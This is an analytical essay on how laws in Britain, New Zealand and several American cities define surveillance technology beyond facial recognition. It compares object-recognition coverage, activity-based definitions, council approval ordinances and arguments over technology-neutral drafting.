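San Francisco's ban on face recognition took effect quickly, but it doesn't stop the city's police from searching footage for a particular jacket. A legislature that wants to cover both kinds of search can define surveillance by what it does to people rather than by the tool used. Britain has spent a year considering such a definition for its police. New Zealand has adopted one for biometric data, and since 2016 a number of American cities and counties have required their elected representatives to approve almost any surveillance technology. These definitions cover many of the methods that facial recognition laws miss, but they can also cover phones, payroll software and ordinary cameras, so somebody has to separate the harmless uses from the rest.

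### Britain's three groups of technology

The rules on police facial recognition in Britain are hard to follow, as the Home Office (2025) acknowledged in *Consultation on a new legal framework*. A resident of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's own documents to understand why police may scan faces on the high street. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, asked which technologies a new statute should cover, and offered three groups:

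- Biometric technologies match things such as fingerprints, DNA and faces.
- Inferential technologies analyse the body and its movements to infer emotions or actions. One example is software that alerts police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot.
- Object recognition finds things such as hats, bags and vehicles. In the example, police search hundreds of hours of high street footage for the route of a wanted person in a particular colour and style of jacket.

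The jacket example describes attribute search, which BIPA and San Francisco's ban do not cover. The Home Office accepted that these tools might not use biometric data but asked about them anyway, so it avoided the argument over whether clothing or build counts as biometric.

The groups are defined by what the software analyses, so some products don't fit neatly into one. A product that searches by face, walk and coat together belongs to two groups. A program that works out who wrote an anonymous post belongs to none, because it analyses neither a body nor an object. The consultation also left out secret surveillance, which other legislation covers.

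Privacy International (2026) complained that the proposal did not mention gait analysis or iris recognition. The consultation mentions both, but only in the text around its table, which lists fingerprints, DNA and faces. If a specialist campaign group can mistake a few examples for the full list, a police force could do the same with a statute drafted this way.

### Defining the activity

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that a closed list of technologies would need revision almost as soon as it came into force. They instead drafted a definition based on activities. It covers acquiring, monitoring, analysing or otherwise processing "biometric, physiological, behavioural or bodily information", as well as the automated analysis or tracking of images of someone's possessions, clothes or distinguishing features.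 The definition applies to police forces and to any organisation acting for law enforcement, public safety or crime prevention.

The words about clothes and possessions cover the jacket. Oswald and colleagues have found that British police forces are exploring tools that filter footage by clothing or objects, citing a trial of BriefCam by Cumbria police. Because their definition doesn't require police to learn anyone's name, it covers software that follows an unnamed pedestrian across 20 cameras. The AI Act's definition of identification arguably leaves out such software.

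The words about bodily information cover far too much, because "automated" appears only in the other half of the definition. An officer who writes down that a suspect is tall and limps has acquired bodily information. A shop guard who watches a customer is monitoring behaviour to prevent crime. Police employees who unlock their work phones with their faces process biometric information, so Britain could repeat San Francisco's trouble with iPhones. Oswald and colleagues made the wording broad on purpose and offered it only as an example. Adding "by automated means" would exclude the officer's notes and the guard, and an exception for checking a device's user would exclude the phones.

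JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposes a shorter test based on purpose and function. The statute would cover tools that police or others use for law enforcement and that "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile individuals or groups". The test isn't limited to particular kinds of data, so it can cover a language model that unmasks an anonymous writer. It can also cover the French software that counted people on station platforms, since that software monitors groups.

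An ordinary CCTV camera monitors people too. British forces also use AI to triage non-emergency calls, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), the announcement of a parliamentary investigation into police technology. Software that marks some callers as vulnerable arguably classifies individuals. Read literally, the two tests give these results:

| What happens | Group in the consultation | Oswald and colleagues' definition | JUSTICE's test |
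|---|---|---|---|
| Police search recordings for a face | Biometric | Covered | Covered |
| Police follow a jacket from camera to camera | Object recognition | Covered | Covered |
| Software reports that someone has collapsed | Inferential | Covered | Covered, if police use it for law enforcement |
| A language model names the author of anonymous posts | None | Arguable: posts may be "behavioural information" | Covered |
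| An officer unlocks a work phone by face | Biometric | Covered | Probably not: unlocking is not a policing purpose |
| A detective watches CCTV by eye | None | Covered: the detective monitors behaviour | Arguable: a camera is a tool that monitors |

In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (Webster, 2026) suggested a still wider definition, under which the regulated activities could include the "automated processing of data relating to a person" by a law enforcement body. That is close to the scope of data protection law, and it includes police payroll software. A definition this wide would miss very little, but it would not help a police force decide which of its systems need special care.

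### Forbidden unless the law allows it

How much an over-inclusive definition matters depends on the legal consequences of being covered. Webster, like Oswald and colleagues, wants to copy the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which makes it an offence to intercept communications without lawful authority. Using a covered technology would likewise be an offence unless the police met the statute's conditions. JUSTICE also wants to bar police from using these tools unless they meet the criteria.

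British police now rely partly on common law powers, so they can argue that they may use a new way of following people until a court or Parliament stops them. Under the proposals, they would have to show that the law allows it before using it.

A wider definition would delay useful tools too. A force that wanted the suicide-spot software would need legal permission first, even though few people would object to its use. JUSTICE would also limit the technologies to preventing or detecting serious harm. If that limit applied to everything its test covers, a detective could not use software to find a stolen bicycle in a day's footage. Criminal penalties make vague wording riskier, because an officer could face prosecution depending on whether looking for a bag counts as "tracking".

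Oswald and colleagues would address this by sorting activities into low, medium and high risk. Only high-risk ones would need advance approval from an independent regulator and certified technology. An officer's notebook would presumably be low-risk and carry few duties. This is reasonable, but the hard question becomes how risky a system is rather than whether it is covered. That question has also proved difficult in the EU, where the appliedAI Institute could not decide on the risk class of 40% of the systems it examined under the draft AI Act.

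Liberty, a civil liberties group, prefers to limit the reasons for using a technology. It advocates a model inspired by the AI Act, with independent authorisation and a restricted list of legitimate purposes in legislation. A list of purposes stays relevant longer than a list of tools, because police will need to find kidnappers whatever technology they use. However, the law must still specify which tools the list applies to.

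### An argument for leaving some things out

Gikay (2026), who teaches law at Brunel University of London, supports a wide scope in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* but worries that campaigners' conditions would make useful technology unworkable. He would cover object recognition in principle and leave the details to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act. He would exclude number-plate readers.

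He gives two reasons for excluding plate readers. The first is that Britain already has detailed rules for them. This is persuasive, because a second set of duties would add paperwork without necessarily adding protection. The second is that they don't use biometric data or anything similarly intrusive. This is weaker, because a plate leads to a name much more directly than a jacket does. If the law aims to control how police identify and follow people, it would be odd for it to cover tracking someone by their jacket but not by their number plate.

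Gikay also doubts that object recognition works well enough, and sees a significant risk that police will attribute an object to the wrong person. Published tests of clothing-based searches partly support that doubt, especially when people have changed clothes. Poor accuracy is a reason to set conditions early, because an unreliable tool can send officers to the wrong home. Gikay's view is close to this, since he would restrict such tools to supporting human decisions.

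Gikay also argues that a wide statute gives police a legal basis for tools they might now hesitate to try. He mentions software that detects shoplifting from gestures, which he says would be difficult even to pilot without a legal framework. A wide definition can therefore increase surveillance as well as safeguards, depending on whether the statute attaches powers or duties to it.

### What the government decided

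The government replied on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute on "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" that sets "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies that use them. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of the public.

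The December proposal was limited to law enforcement, but the new framework would also apply to certain safeguarding work by public bodies in England and Wales. Businesses would get a separate code. Webster had warned that regulating police strictly and everyone else loosely would create a "perverse two-tier system", in which police might rely on data from shops with lower standards. A separate code may reduce that difference, but this depends largely on whether anyone can enforce it.

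The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new watchdog that would oversee "current and future technologies" and could ask a court to stop a force that failed to comply. The announcement's most specific rule is narrower and applies only to facial recognition. Police use of it would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers could use it only where they believe wanted people might be present. That rule would not cover a force that followed people by their clothing, although the watchdog might oversee it.

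The Police Reform Bill will have to settle what counts as "similar technologies". When Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, commented in mid-November, the government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed a commitment to "future proof oversight" and called Parliament's ability to add technologies later "essential". He still wanted to know, among other things, what the Act itself would contain, what the government would leave to a code of practice, and who would judge whether a particular technology is effective and acceptable.

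One consultation question was whether the list of technologies should be flexible or whether Parliament should consider each new one. Letting ministers add to the list by regulations would make it easier to keep the law up to date, but it would weaken Parliament's control, because members normally cannot amend regulations and very rarely reject them. The EU chose a middle course by letting the Commission add high-risk uses only within eight fixed areas.

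### New Zealand's code

New Zealand put its wider rule in a legally binding privacy code. The Privacy Commissioner's Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 applies to both businesses and public agencies. It covers automated systems that verify, identify or categorise people from their bodies or behaviour, which the AI Act treats as separate operations. The code came into force on 3 November 2025, and organisations that already used biometrics had until August 2026 to comply.

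An organisation must have good reason to think its system will work, and the benefits must be proportionate to the effect on people's privacy. The organisation must also tell people about the processing. The code restricts using biometrics to infer things such as emotions or ethnicity, with some exceptions.

This avoids several gaps in the American laws. The same code covers shops and government offices, and it applies to software that recognises people by their walk as well as by their face. It does not cover software that recognises people by a jacket or a car, because neither is part of the body, so only the country's general privacy rules apply.

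The code's main drawback is uncertainty, because nobody can tell from the word "proportionate" whether a particular shop has enough theft to justify scanning its customers. Australian retailers have the same difficulty, as the Bunnings case showed. By contrast, a shop owner can read San Francisco's definition and know whether a product is face recognition.

### American cities that approve surveillance technology

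The American version is procedural. In 2016, Santa Clara County, California, passed an ordinance that required departments to get the elected board's approval before using surveillance technology. The ACLU promoted a similar model law, and more than 20 cities and counties have adopted some version. Departments usually have to publish a policy on how they will use the technology and report on it each year.

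These ordinances typically define surveillance technology as any device or software that can collect or process information associated with a person or group. They don't ban anything by themselves, but they let elected members discuss a tool such as Veritone's Track without first deciding whether it is biometric.

San Diego had a good reason to want a broad surveillance law. The city installed thousands of "smart" streetlights to save energy and collect traffic data, and residents later learned that police were using their cameras for investigations. A ban on facial recognition would not have covered this use. In 2022 the city adopted an ordinance that covered a very wide range of technology, including technology the city already owned.

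Departments then had to list their technologies, and the lists ran to hundreds of items. If a city has 300 technologies to review and its council can deal with five a month, the last one waits five years. Unless the ordinance provides a shorter route, the council spends as much time on a camera that worries nobody as on one that follows people across the city. San Diego first gave its departments more time and then, in 2024, narrowed the ordinance.

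San Francisco had a similar backlog. Its voters loosened the approval rule in March 2024 through Proposition E. The measure made exceptions for drones and cameras, and it let police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors. Police may continue using the technology after that unless the Board votes to reject the policy.

The second change is important because under Proposition E, police can use the technology if the Board does nothing, whereas under the 2019 ordinance they could not. The definition is as wide as before, but it protects people less, and a reader who compared only the definitions would miss this.

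Neither city's experience shows that a wide definition has to fail. The simplest fix is to require a vote only on high-risk uses, as San Jose does. That depends on someone classifying the uses honestly, and a department that wants a product has an incentive to call it low-risk.

### Is the face a special case?

Bruce Schneier argued in 2020 that banning facial recognition alone misses the point. He divides modern surveillance into identifying people, correlating what is known about them, and discriminating, by which he means treating people differently as a result. A phone's hardware address, a payment card or a number plate can identify people in place of the face, and the correlation and discrimination continue as before. Schneier therefore wants rules on when anyone may identify people without their consent, and on the data brokers who combine and sell records.

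Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger take the opposite view of the face in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), which calls for a complete ban on facial recognition. They argue that people can't easily hide or change their faces, that governments and companies hold huge collections of named faces, and that the cameras are already in place. They add that a face is central to a person's identity in a way that a fingerprint is not, and that an organisation can easily turn an ordinary collection of pictures into an identification system.

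Some of the reasons for regulating facial recognition apply equally to other methods. Clothing searches use the same cameras, and they work even when a person is filmed from behind. An organisation can turn its existing footage into a tracking system just by buying software. However, police can use a face, unlike a coat, to find out a stranger's name.

Hartzog and Selinger are more persuasive about naming strangers, and Schneier about following people. A protester may fear both, but a law can treat them differently, as San Francisco's did in 2019 when it banned face recognition and required approval for other surveillance technology. A legislature that agreed with Schneier could still begin with a ban on facial recognition, because a law on all identification would draw objections from businesses that use cards, phones or loyalty schemes, and might never pass.

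### Does naming a technology make legislatures look again?

Lawyers have argued for decades about technology-neutral law, meaning law worded so that it doesn't depend on any particular technology. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), shows that the phrase can mean treating conduct online and offline alike, not favouring one technology over its competitors, or writing a law that will last. These aims can conflict with legal certainty, because wording abstract enough to last may leave people unsure what they are allowed to do today. One way to reconcile the aims with certainty is to put general rules in a statute and details in regulations that are easier to change, which is roughly what Webster and Gikay recommend for Britain.

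Paul Ohm defends laws that name specific technologies in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). When the technology changes, such a law no longer fits, and legislators have to debate the new version. A technology-neutral law can extend without any debate to new methods that legislators never considered.

The argument depends on whether the law gives police a power or restricts them. If it gives them a power, narrow wording means that police have to ask legislators for anything broader. If it restricts them, narrow wording leaves new methods unrestricted, and the people under surveillance have to ask for a new law. They may not know that the method exists, as the ACLU did not know about Track until reporters called. Even when legislators revisit the law, they may leave the gap open, as Congress did with silent video in 1986.

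Several legislatures have reopened their surveillance laws, which allows a rough test of Ohm's claim:

| Law | What it covered | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's body-camera ban | Biometric surveillance through cameras that officers wear or carry | January 2020 | Lapsed in January 2023 |
| Virginia's ban | Facial recognition by local police | July 2021 | Relaxed from July 2022 |
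| New Orleans' ban | Facial recognition and some other tools | December 2020 | Relaxed in July 2022 |
| San Diego's ordinance | Almost any surveillance technology | 2022 | Narrowed in 2024 |
| San Francisco's approval rule | Almost any surveillance technology | July 2019 | Loosened in March 2024 |

California's ban was written to expire after three years, so it is the clearest case of a law that made legislators reconsider. They did not renew it. A future technology did not cause this outcome, because facial recognition was more capable in 2023 than when the ban began. An expiry date favours whoever benefits if legislators pass no new law, which in California was the police.

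Virginia fits Ohm's account better. Its 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it, so police had to ask. A year later the legislature allowed listed uses, with conditions that included a score of at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and a ban on live tracking in public places. People who wanted a complete ban lost, but the state might never have written these rules if police had simply kept using the technology. New Orleans also replaced its ban with conditions, allowing searches in certain violent crime cases, but police later received face alerts from a private network outside those conditions.

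These places reconsidered their bans because the bans were due to expire or because police wanted the technology back, not because a new technology had made the wording obsolete. Legislators also reopened the wide ordinances in San Diego and San Francisco, so naming a single technology isn't what led them to revisit these laws. The comparison is limited, since all five laws were included because somebody had weakened them. San Francisco's and Boston's bans on face recognition remain in force, and the EU added two named bans to its list in 2026.

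Ohm's argument is more useful as advice on drafting the British bill. The Home Office wants a framework that supports the "adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". Such a framework would grant powers as well as impose duties. If ministers could extend both to a new technology by regulation, police could gain a new power with little debate. Parliament could instead make the duties apply automatically to any tool that identifies or follows people, including tools not yet invented, and require a separate Act for each new power to use one.
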